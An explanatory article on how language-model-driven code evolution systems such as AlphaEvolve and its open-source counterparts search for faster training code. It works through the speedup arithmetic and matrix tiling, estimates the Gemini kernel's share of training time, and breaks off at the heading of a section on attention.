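# Evolving code with language models to make AI training cheaper

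## What makes training expensive, and what can a code search change?

Code evolution improves a computer program by automated trial and error. A search keeps a pool of programs, uses a large language model to rewrite some of them, scores the results and builds on the best. Each rewritten version is called a candidate program. An automatic test, the evaluator, runs the candidate and returns its scores, which the search compares with those of a baseline, the program or setting that engineers already use. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Google DeepMind and reports that the system sped up the training of the language model it uses.

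Training is an attractive target for code search because it costs so much. The research group Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Hardware is usually the largest cost of developing a model. An earlier Epoch AI study put it at 47–67% of the total, with research staff at 29–49% and energy at only 2–6%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and faster training code makes many of those cheaper too.

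### One step, repeated

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Training repeats the same step on one batch of text after another. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides a step into three parts: a forward pass runs the batch through the model, a backward pass computes how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly (the gradients), and an optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters. Recent batches hold 4 to 60 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which takes about 350,000 steps.

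These steps run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and Google's equivalent is the TPU. The chapter *How to Think About TPUs* in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model describes a TPU as basically a matrix multiplication machine attached to a stack of fast memory. One TPU v5p can do about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a single v5p working at half its peak speed would need roughly 870 years. The textbook's chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* estimates that 18,823 of them could do it in about 17 days.

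Even if time were not a constraint, training a large model would have to be split across GPUs because one GPU does not have enough memory. Hugging Face puts the parameters, gradients and optimizer records for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 1,120 gigabytes, while an H100 GPU holds 80. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. According to the tutorial *The Life of a Token* (2026), the total is often 4 to 10 times the size of the model.

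Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, in which each layer of the model multiplies its incoming activations by a matrix of parameters. A kernel is the program that carries out one such operation on an accelerator. A large model needs few different multiplications. When *LM-SimBench* (2026) profiled one accelerator in a training set-up for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, a small set of matrix shapes accounted for most of the time spent on matrix operations. Attention, the operation that lets each token draw on others in the same text, is a comparatively small share of the arithmetic in larger models, though the share grows with the length of the text.

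Moving data also takes time. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* calculates that the matrix unit of a TPU v5e can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to load one byte from the chip's main memory. Multiplying large matrices uses each loaded number often enough to keep that unit busy. Simpler operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, use each number only once, so memory speed limits how fast they run. The links between chips are slower still, and the chips have to exchange parameters, activations or gradients in every step because no chip holds everything.

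The proportions vary widely between set-ups. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) profiled two ways of dividing the same shortened model among 256 GPUs. With their own method, two kinds of communication held up the arithmetic for 8% and 5% of the step. With a more traditional arrangement, which passes data through the chips like an assembly line, the first group of GPUs spent 29% of its step on transfers and on waiting for other groups. In *DMuon-2* (2026), a single kind of transfer between machines took half the step on 128 GPUs. The benefit of making a kernel twice as fast therefore depends on the profile of the run.

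### From a faster part to a cheaper run

Given the profile, the arithmetic is short. Suppose a step takes time T and one part of it takes a fraction f of that time. If the part becomes s times faster, it now takes fT/s, while the remaining (1 − f)T stays as it was. The new total is T(1 − f + f/s), so the step has become shorter by the fraction

f(1 − 1/s).

In a hypothetical example, a kernel takes 20% of the step's time (f = 0.2). Making it twice as fast (s = 2) shortens the step by 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Speeding up this kernel can never shorten the step by more than 20%, however fast it gets.

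That ceiling can be low in practice. In another of Fan and colleagues' tests, a step took about 0.92 seconds (calculated from the reported throughput), of which about 71 milliseconds went to miscellaneous operations that process each number separately. That makes f about 0.08. Doubling the speed of all that code would shorten the step by about 4%, and eliminating its running time would shorten it by 8%.

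A training run repeats the same step over and over, so saving a fraction of each step saves nearly the same fraction of the run. Engineers therefore care about percentages that would be trivial elsewhere. One percent of the 17-day Llama 3 run above is about four hours on each of 18,823 chips, or roughly 77,000 chip-hours.

The formula assumes that the parts run one after another. Accelerators usually compute and communicate at the same time, so a step takes somewhere between the longer of the two times and their sum. If 100 milliseconds of arithmetic overlaps perfectly with 90 milliseconds of communication, the step takes 100 milliseconds. Halving the communication saves nothing, because the arithmetic still takes 100 milliseconds. Halving the arithmetic shortens the step only to 90 milliseconds, because the communication still takes that long. The formula, with f = 1 and s = 2, would predict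 50. So f must count only time when no other useful work is running, and even then the formula holds only until another piece of work becomes the bottleneck.

For the same reason, rearranging work can save time without making any single operation faster. Fan and colleagues compared their method with an existing one on 256 GPUs. In the existing method, 80% of the time spent on transfers that collect parameters during the backward pass was exposed, meaning that no computation ran alongside them. Their method reduced this to 20% and made the backward pass 18.3% shorter.

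Developers often report gains in training throughput, the amount of training data processed per unit of time, rather than the time saved. A run that processes 25% more data per hour needs 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the time for the same data, so it finishes in 20% less time. A throughput gain of g cuts the time by g/(1 + g). The difference between the two percentages hardly matters at 1%, but it does at 30%. "30% faster" could mean 30% more throughput, which is 23% less time, or 30% less time, which is 43% more throughput.

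### The layers a search could edit

Several layers of code lie between a researcher's idea and the arithmetic on a chip. A search can work on any layer for which someone can write an evaluator.

| Layer | What an edit might change | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training script | The model's design, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each point in the run) | Mainly algorithmic |
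| Parallelization code | How chips divide the model and when they exchange data | Systems |
| Kernels | How one operation runs on one accelerator | Systems |
| Compiler | How the script becomes instructions for the chip, and which of them run at the same time | Systems |
| Job scheduler | Which jobs run on which machines in a data center | Systems |
| Chip design | The circuits that do the arithmetic | Systems, once the new chips exist |

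A systems gain is a saving from running the same training computation faster. An algorithmic gain is a saving from changing the training method so that less computation reaches the same quality. The formula that Denain and Wu use to estimate the cost of a training run keeps the two apart nicely:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilization here is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into the forward and backward passes. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations. Better kernels, compilers and parallelization code raise utilization, and a better chip design can raise the peak speed. Job scheduling isn't quite part of the formula, since it mostly affects how many of the machines a company has paid for are in use.

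Training Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100s with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at 35% utilization, that would take about 5.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $10 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Raising utilization by a quarter, to just under 44%, would cut the cost to about $8 million. A new optimizer that reached the same quality with 20% fewer operations would save the same amount, if each step still ran as efficiently as before.

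The two kinds of gain can affect each other. Muon, a fairly recent optimizer, computes each update from a whole matrix, whereas the more common AdamW treats every parameter separately. Muon therefore needs extra communication when a matrix is spread over many chips, and it has to save enough steps to make up for the added time. The design of the model also affects speed. According to Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, architectural choices can permanently limit performance. For example, many TPUs multiply in blocks of 128 by 128 numbers, so smaller matrices leave part of the unit idle.

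Novikov and colleagues use a small image classifier only to illustrate how their system edits a training script. In the example, the language model proposes deepening the network from three blocks to six and replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW. But the four engineering problems they tackled in Google's own infrastructure were all on the systems side: job scheduling, matrix multiplication kernels, TPU circuits and the running time of attention.

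I would not read that as an accident of taste, and one plausible reason is the cost of checking.

A systems change is supposed to leave the trained model as it was, so an evaluator can time the new code and compare its output with the old. Fan and colleagues also trained a 31.6-billion-parameter model for 158,900 steps, about a trillion tokens, with and without their method. The two validation losses (the error on text held out from training) differed by 0.16% on average. An algorithmic change is meant to produce a different model, so the evaluator has to train a model to find out whether the change is an improvement. Full-size runs are infeasible for thousands of candidates, so researchers use proxy runs, which are short or small training runs that they hope will predict the results of a large one.

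Human engineers also work on all these layers. Fan and colleagues changed parallelization code and got 1.05 to 1.55 times the throughput of an existing implementation, depending on the model and the number of GPUs. A code search has to find improvements that engineers have missed or have not had time to make.

### Evolutionary search, and why random edits fail

Evolutionary search is decades older than language models. It starts with a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. Selection picks parents, preferably those with high scores, and mutation alters them to produce offspring. Some versions also combine parts of two parents. The offspring are scored, the weaker candidates are dropped, and the cycle repeats. The method is widely applicable because it works without a theory of why a solution succeeds, but it requires a great many evaluations.

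Evolutionary search over computer programs is called genetic programming, and mutation has always been its weak spot. A small change to one parameter of a neural network usually changes the network's behavior slightly, but changing one character of code may do nothing or may stop the program from running. *Satori-SWE* (2025), which evolves fixes for software bugs, gives the example of random changes that leave a program referring to undefined variables.

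Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, measured how often a single mutation could fix all the bugs in a function. The function adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and they introduced up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor). With conventional random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. Such a fall is expected if every repair has to happen by luck. If each repair had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure), all five would occur together about once in 100,000 attempts.

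A language model with just 300 million parameters fixed all five bugs in one edit. It had learned from changes that human programmers made to code, each with a short message describing its purpose. The edits within such a change tend to be related. For example, someone who renames a variable renames it everywhere. Adding bugs hardly affected the model's success until the fifth, the wrong divisor, which was a different kind of mistake from the other four.

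A code edit that runs does not necessarily improve the program. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) points out that a small change can alter nearly everything a program does, while a larger rewrite can leave its behavior intact, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. *Satori-SWE* found that models conventionally fine-tuned to write a fix from a bug description struggled to improve existing fixes.

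## How does AlphaEvolve turn one program into a better one?

An AlphaEvolve search involves thousands of edits, far too many for a person to review, so people do most of their work before the search starts.

### What the user writes

The user supplies a program that already runs. It can perform badly; Novikov and colleagues allow even functions that only return a constant. Special comments mark the start and end of each block that AlphaEvolve can edit, and the rest of the code stays the same. The user also writes the evaluator, a function named `evaluate` that returns one or more scores. Higher scores are better, so to minimize running time, the function returns the negative of the running time.

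In the paper's image classifier example, the editable blocks contain the neural network, the optimizer and the list of settings to try. The `evaluate` function is outside these blocks, so the language model can't rewrite the test, though a candidate program can still exploit a weakness in it.

The time this preparation takes varies a lot, even within mathematics. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and usually needed at most a few hours to set one up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their specifications, because they discovered some constraints only as results came in.

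### One turn of the loop

After that, the system repeats a short cycle:

```
until the budget runs out:
    choose a parent and a few other programs from the database
    write a prompt that shows them with their scores
    ask a language model for edits to the parent
    apply the edits to get a child program
    run evaluate on the child
    store the child and its scores in the database
```

The model has to change the parent program and can draw ideas from the others. In the classifier example, the prompt first shows an earlier program, a plain network of three convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image), which classified 79.6% of the test images correctly. It then shows the parent, which has one convolutional layer followed by three residual blocks (groups of layers that add their input to their output) and classified 86.2% correctly. A second score, based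 on how much probability the network gives to the right answers, rose from 0.230 to 0.387, and the average of the two scores rose from 0.513 to 0.624. Comparing the two programs gives the model a hint about what works. The prompt ends with the format for edits and a request for a new idea.

The model's reply begins with a short argument that three blocks are few, so a larger network with more regularization (a guard against memorizing the training images) should do better. Two edits follow, each with a passage to find and the text that replaces it. One edit doubles the number of blocks, from one to two at each width. The other switches from Adam to AdamW and sets a weight decay of 0.0001, which pulls the parameters slightly towards zero.

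The passage the model wants to replace must match the current code exactly. This format lets the model change a few lines of a long file without writing out the rest. For very short programs or complete rewrites, users can have the model write the whole block of code instead.

AlphaEvolve then applies the edits and sends the child to `evaluate`, which must measure the six-block network the same way it measured the earlier ones. The example doesn't give the child's score. An average above 0.624 would make it the best of the three programs, and AlphaEvolve could then use it as the parent in a later prompt.

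Users can add equations, code or research papers to the prompt. They can also supply alternative wordings, and the system picks among them at random to get more varied replies. The language model can also propose instructions, which AlphaEvolve keeps in a separate database, so the prompts can evolve too. The white paper does not explain how AlphaEvolve scores these instructions. An open-source system described in *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) scores each prompt by the best program it has ever produced, so failures don't lower the score.

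The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied most of the suggestions, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Georgiev and colleagues later compared a strong model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it was still roughly 15 times cheaper if its replies were equally long. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions. Runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than mixed runs, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

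AlphaEvolve also requests new candidates while earlier ones are still running. In tests by Georgiev and colleagues, 20 parallel threads beat the best published result on one problem much sooner than 2 threads did, but made more calls to the language model in total.

### Running and scoring the candidates

Evaluating a candidate can take anywhere from seconds to around 100 compute-hours. At 100 hours each, a thousand candidates would need 100,000 compute-hours. AlphaEvolve therefore lets users arrange tests in stages of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in the earlier ones. If every candidate gets a one-hour test and only the best tenth go on to the full 100-hour test, the total falls to 11,000 compute-hours. However, the short test may reject a program that would have scored best on the long one.

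Long evaluations also limit how many edits can build on one another. If each evaluation takes 100 hours on one machine, a chain of 15 edits takes at least 1,500 hours, or about two months. Splitting each evaluation evenly across 100 machines cuts that to 15 hours, but the total amount of computing stays the same.

An evaluator for accelerator code has to check that the answers are right before it measures speed. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) at Google describe one they used to speed up computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. For one of the two encryption schemes, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the expected answers. It also rejected changes that weakened the encryption. If a candidate passed these checks, it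 was scored by its running time on a real TPU, and AlphaEvolve received a profiler's record of how it had used the chip. The search ran on 100 TPUs and within 24 hours cut the time of one central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds. A programmer still reviews the winning code before it enters the library.

AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade a candidate on qualities that are hard to write into a formula, such as how simple the code is, and add the grade to the other scores.

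Novikov and colleagues found that even when they cared about only one score, optimizing for several often improved the result on that one. They suspect that programs that excel on different scores tend to work differently, so showing the model a mixture of them leads to more varied proposals.

### What the database keeps

A search that always edits the best program so far tends to get stuck, because the way to a much better program may lead through worse ones. Novikov and colleagues address this in a single sentence, saying that the database follows an algorithm "inspired by a combination of" two older methods, MAP-Elites and island populations.

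MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robots. The user picks some features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. This gives a grid in which one cell might hold tall, light robots and another short, heavy ones. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of the robot in it.
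2. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight.
3. Find the cell that matches its height and weight.
4. Put the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the current occupant.

A slow robot thus stays in the grid as long as it is the fastest of its kind. In a hypothetical grid that sorts programs by length, the best short kernel might run in 10 milliseconds and the best long one in 12. A search that keeps only the fastest program drops the long kernel. MAP-Elites keeps it, and an edit to it might later produce one that runs in 8 milliseconds. The improved version can land in a different cell from its parent, so progress on one kind of program may help another.

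Splitting the population into islands, which evolve separately, keeps the programs varied. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, which starts every island with a copy of the same program. Each prompt uses programs from only one island, and the new program goes back to that island. To drop searches that have stalled, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest every four hours. It restarts each of them with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

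Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every test input. It picks group i, with overall score sᵢ, with a probability proportional to

exp(sᵢ / T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the search favors high scores. If two groups score 10 and 8, the better group is about 7.4 times as likely to supply the next program when T = 1, but only about 1.6 times as likely when T = 4. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and then resets it, so the search alternates between exploring broadly and concentrating on the best programs. Within a group, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs.

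People outside Google know little about how AlphaEvolve combines the two methods. The white paper does not say which features define its grid, how many islands there are or how it chooses parents. Gorantala and colleagues mention program length and code complexity as examples of features that keep the population diverse. Developers who wanted to copy the system had to make these choices themselves.

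### Fifteen edits to one program

The white paper also includes the result of a real search for ways to multiply small matrices using fewer multiplications of single numbers. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the textbook method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice needs 49. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, as a sum of simple terms. Each term requires one multiplication, so the aim is to find a sum with as few terms as possible.

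AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these sums, rather than proposing them directly, so one slow call to a language model leads to a large amount of fast computation. The initial program resembled a small training script: it filled the terms with random numbers, measured how far their sum was from the target and used the Adam optimizer to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each candidate from several random starts and scored it on the smallest number of terms that worked and the share of starts that reached that number.

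After 15 mutations, most of the program had changed:

- **Optimizer.** AdamW with weight decay replaced Adam, and the program now added a little random noise to the gradients.
- **Initialization.** The random starting values were only a fifth as large for the same setting.
- **Updates.** After each step, the program added noise that faded over the run, and it compressed large values. The threshold for compression rose and fell in cycles of 2,000 steps.
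- **Loss.** New terms penalized very large values and values far from a whole or half number.
- **Settings.** The number of adjustable settings grew from 2 to 13.

The preference for whole and half numbers suits the evaluator, which rounds every value to one of them to make sure that the method is exact. The researchers had also asked for nearly round values in the prompt. The best-known result of this line of work is a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

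Not every addition works as its comment describes. One piece of code, under the heading "Hallucination loss", replaces some values with random ones to encourage exploration. The printed program does this after it sums the terms, so the replacement affects only the penalties and not the comparison with the target. The search selects programs by score and has no step that checks whether the explanations in the code are true.

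A chain of 15 useful edits seems long. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems, with 100 iterations per run. The median chain from the initial program to the best one had six edits on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most iterations did not contribute to the best program. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted.

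### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch already had the main parts of this loop in 2023, but it worked on much smaller pieces of code. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
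| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Larger language models | No benefit | Better results |
| Scores | One | One or several |

FunSearch's users wrote a fixed program skeleton, and the model filled in the one function that made the important decisions. The prompt contained two earlier versions of that function, with the better one second, and then an empty third version for the model to complete. Success could depend on luck. On one hard problem, finding a very large set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, only 4 of 140 runs reached the record size of 512.

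For training code, the number of samples matters most. A million 20-minute tests take about three months on the 150 CPU evaluators that Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used. If each test needed an hour on an accelerator, a million tests would take more than a year on 100 accelerators, and a thousand would take ten hours. Kernels and small training runs became practical targets only once thousands of samples were enough.

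### Open versions

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but an open-source imitation appeared within days of the white paper. Its announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes the same four components: a prompt sampler, a group of language models, a pool of evaluators and a program database. OpenEvolve uses a MAP-Elites grid and several islands. As a test, its developer repeated one of AlphaEvolve's problems, packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The initial program reached a sum of about 1.87. Later versions arranged the circles in rings and then in a grid. The final version called a standard numerical optimizer and reached 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

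When progress stalled, the developer enlarged the population, added an island and changed the prompt to suggest optimization techniques. The breakthrough program used one of those techniques.

ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, aims to use fewer samples. It beat AlphaEvolve's result on the circle problem with only 150 (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). One of its rules for choosing parents multiplies a program's performance weight by 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of children the program already has. Of two equally good programs, one with no children is therefore ten times as likely to be the next parent as one with nine. ShinkaEvolve also compares each proposed program with those on the same island before running it. If the code is too similar to an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This saves evaluations, which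 are often the expensive part.

ShinkaEvolve also tracks which language models have produced the largest improvements and calls those more often. It regularly summarizes what has worked so far and adds this advice to later prompts.

CodeEvolve, the system with the scored prompts, switches between refining good programs and exploring. To refine a program, it shows the model that program's recent ancestors, so that the next edit continues in the same direction. To explore, it leaves out the ancestors and first has a language model write a new prompt. It explores more often when scores stop improving. It also exchanges good programs between neighboring islands, but doesn't share each island's best one, which keeps the islands from becoming alike. Assumpção and colleagues report better results than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets.

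### Agents that test their own edits

In all of these systems, the language model normally cannot run the edit it writes. If the code contains a trivial mistake, the model can receive that feedback only in a later prompt, after the faulty code has used up an evaluation. Several newer systems replace the single reply with a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and respond to the results.

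In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the change with two formulas. In AlphaEvolve, a new program comes from Generate(Sample(P)), where fixed rules draw examples from the population P and the model writes one candidate. In their system at Nvidia, it comes from Agent(P, K, f). The agent chooses which earlier programs to study, consults a collection of technical documents K, and can run the scoring function f any number of times. It submits a new version only when the code is correct and at least as fast as the best so far.

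The team ran the agent for seven days on an attention kernel for Nvidia's B200 GPU. It explored more than 500 ideas and submitted 40 versions. When the agent stalled or went in circles, a supervising process suggested new directions. The agent worked on a single line of successive versions, with no islands or grid. The team chose this setup to study the agent by itself, but in principle it could also work within a larger population.

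*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the population. Each island has its own agent, which remembers its earlier attempts and can run up to ten experiments before each submission. The agent can't access the official evaluator or its test data, so it has to write its own tests.

One task was to pack items of different sizes, arriving one at a time, into as few bins as possible. An agent first simulated 400 sequences of items with the standard rule, which puts each item where it leaves the least space. It found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item. It then estimated how much waste to expect from each amount of remaining space, built a new rule from these estimates and tuned it on its own data. On the hidden test, the first program it submitted reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum from 6.6% to 5.4%.

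Across two tasks and three language models, the agents matched OpenEvolve's final results within 20 official evaluations in five of six cases, while OpenEvolve had run for 180 iterations. Without the agents' private experiments, the same system did about as well as OpenEvolve, which suggests that the experiments made the difference. They also made language model fees several times higher, though the average per run never exceeded about $4.50. These experiments were quick simulations, but on a training script they would also need accelerator time, which a count of official evaluations would not include.

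## How did a 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%?

AlphaEvolve's best-known training result came from changing the rule that decides how one kernel cuts large matrices into blocks. The kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Block size doesn't affect the product but can greatly affect how long the multiplication takes.

### Cutting matrices into blocks

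A TPU has to multiply two large matrices piece by piece. *How To Scale Your Model* describes how the chip copies pieces of both matrices from its main memory into a much smaller on-chip memory, feeds them to the matrix unit and copies the results back. Main memory is the slow part, since the on-chip memory can supply the matrix unit about 22 times as fast.

Every number in the product combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. Computing a 128-by-128 block of the product therefore requires 128 complete rows and 128 complete columns. The next block across uses the same rows with different columns, and the chip usually has to load those rows again, so larger blocks reduce the amount of repeated loading.

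JAX's *Matrix Multiplication*, a guide to writing kernels with Google's JAX library, gives a formula for the total. Suppose the first matrix has m rows and k columns, the second has k rows and n columns, and each block of the product has r rows and c columns. The chip then moves

(mkn/c + mkn/r + mn) × bytes per number.

The terms count the loading of the first matrix, the loading of the second and the writing of the product. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with 2 bytes per number, the formula and the published speeds of a TPU v5e give these figures:

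| | 128 × 128 blocks | 512 × 512 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the product | 1,024 | 64 |
| Data moved | 2.18 GB | 0.57 GB |
| Time to move the data | 2.7 ms | 0.70 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic at peak speed | 0.70 ms | 0.70 ms |
| On-chip memory needed | 0.25 MiB | 4 MiB |

The larger blocks cut the traffic to about a quarter. Loading then takes about as long as the arithmetic, so a chip that did both at once could keep its matrix unit busy nearly all the time. With the small blocks, the unit would be idle about three quarters of the time.

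This takes 16 times as much on-chip memory. The memory figures, in MiB (about 1.05 million bytes each), assume that the rows and columns arrive in square pieces the same size as the output block. The chip needs room for two copies of each input and output piece, because it moves some while it works on others. It also keeps running totals, which take 4 bytes per number instead of 2.

JAX's timings on a real v5e show an even bigger difference. With blocks of 128 in every direction, the multiplication took 11.8 milliseconds and reached 5.9% of the chip's peak speed. With output blocks of 512 × 1,024, and input pieces covering 1,024 numbers of each row and column at a time, it took 0.89 milliseconds and reached 78%. Moving data accounts for only 2.7 of the 11.8 milliseconds. The small blocks also split the work into 32,768 steps instead of 128, and much of the remaining time is probably the fixed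 overhead of each step.

### Why no single size is best

Blocks can also be too large. They may not fit in the on-chip memory, and even if they do, the matrix unit has nothing to work on while the first pieces load. That wait hardly matters in a multiplication with hundreds of steps. But a 1,024 × 1,024 multiplication with the large blocks above has only two steps, and it reached just 8.6% of peak speed. (Part of that is an artifact, because the timing includes the cost of launching the kernel from Python.)

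Kernels can waste work at the edges of a matrix when its dimensions don't divide evenly into blocks. *WAYPOINT* (Srinidhi N, Somwase and colleagues, 2026), a study of matrix multiplication on AMD's processors, lists shapes that language models commonly use, several with a dimension of 2,880. Covering that dimension takes six blocks of 512, which total 3,072, so a kernel that pads the last block does 6.7% more work than it needs to. Blocks of 128 reduce the waste to 2.2% but require far more loading.

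The best block size also depends on the chip. With square blocks of width b and 2 bytes per number, a kernel does roughly b/2 operations for each byte it moves. A TPU v5e can do 240 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, so it needs blocks about 480 wide. According to JAX's *TPU Hardware Reference*, a v6e has 4.7 times the computing speed but only twice the memory speed. It can do about 560 operations per byte loaded, so it needs blocks more than 1,100 wide.

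Whether such blocks fit depends on the chip. Calculated as in the table, blocks 1,024 wide need 16 MiB, which is an eighth of a v6e's on-chip memory but all of a TPU v4 core's. Newer chips don't always have more, since each core of the newer TPU7x has 64 MiB, half as much as a v6e.

Kernels often do more than multiply, which complicates the choice further. Engineers like to fuse the next operation into the kernel to avoid writing the intermediate result to main memory and reading it back. A simple fused operation slows the kernel very little. The JAX guide's kernel still reached 78% of peak speed when it also applied an activation function to each result. But an operation that needs its own data leaves less on-chip memory for the blocks. Fusing can also make a kernel much slower. In *A Debugging Journey into XLA, TPUs, and JAX*, the developer jeffcarp describes a fused kernel that had to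 hold the full length of its rows and columns on the chip. It ran only after jeffcarp raised the memory limit above 16 MiB, and then took 26.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.9 for the standard version.

One way to cope is to tune the kernel for each shape. *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, a guide for users of the TPU training codebase MaxText, recommends starting with blocks that fit on the chip, then trying different sizes and choosing by measurement, without assuming that powers of two are best. This works but is slow. If each of the three block dimensions had eight possible values, and each trial took five seconds to compile and time (both figures are invented), tuning for one shape would take about 43 minutes. Changing the model's matrix shapes would require tuning again.

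The alternative is a tiling heuristic, a rule that returns block sizes immediately for any shape. A toy version could be this short:

```
def choose_blocks(m, k, n):
    if m >= 4096 and n >= 4096:
        return 512, 1024, 1024
    return 256, 512, 256
```

A good rule has to work in far more cases. Novikov and colleagues describe writing one by hand as a major bottleneck, because the engineer has to understand the kernel, the chip, the compiler's quirks and the memory needs of the surrounding code.

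### The Gemini experiment

AlphaEvolve rewrote this rule without changing the kernel itself. Novikov and colleagues automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes to optimize the rule and held back the rest to test whether it also worked on shapes not used in the search. For each candidate rule, the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with the block sizes that the rule chose. The goal was to minimize this time.

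This is close to an ideal target for code evolution. A bad rule makes the kernel slow, or stops it from running if the blocks don't fit, and the evaluator can detect both immediately. The rule doesn't affect what the kernel computes, so the search needs no elaborate test of correctness. (Any change in block size, including one made by a human, can alter the last digits through rounding, because the same numbers are added in a different order.) The tests are also quick, since each multiplication takes only milliseconds.

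On average, the kernel ran 23% faster with the evolved rule than with the rule Google's experts had written. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, and Google deployed the rule in production.

### The kernel's share of training time

Novikov and colleagues do not say how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took, but their two percentages imply an answer. By the formula given earlier, the saving is f(1 − 1/s), where f is the kernel's original share. With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%,

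f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053.

So the kernel took about 5.3% of training time. If "23% speedup" means the kernel needed 23% less time, the share is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%.

This is a fairly rough inference, because the 1% is a rounded number. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of training time could have been anywhere from 2.7% to 8.0%.

The 23% is also an average, and Novikov and colleagues do not say whether they weighted it by each shape's running time. For example, a kernel might handle only two shapes, one that takes 90% of its running time and becomes 5% faster, and another that takes 10% and becomes 41% faster. The unweighted average is 23%, but the kernel's total running time falls by only about 7%. To cut training time by 1%, that kernel would have to have taken about 14% of it.

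The kernel's share of training time, whatever it is exactly, limits how much time further speedups could save. If the original kernel took the estimated 5.3% of training time, the faster one takes about 4.4% of the new, slightly shorter total. Doubling the new kernel's speed would therefore save about 2.2% of training time, and reducing its runtime to zero would save about 4.4%.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, but other code probably handles most of Gemini's matrix multiplications, which would explain why this kernel's share is only about 5%. The compiler generates good matrix multiplication code by itself. In the 4,096 × 4,096 test, its version reached 84% of peak speed, compared with 78% for the hand-written kernel in JAX's guide. Engineers therefore have little reason to write a custom kernel except where the compiler does poorly or where they want to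 fuse an unusual combination of operations. Part of the kernel's work may also overlap with communication between chips, and speeding up that part would save no time.

It is also unclear how Google arrived at the 1%, which Novikov and colleagues call a "corresponding" reduction in training time. They may have timed training with both rules, or they may have calculated the saving from the kernel's share. If they calculated it, any overlap they missed would make the real saving smaller.

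### Faster attention on GPUs

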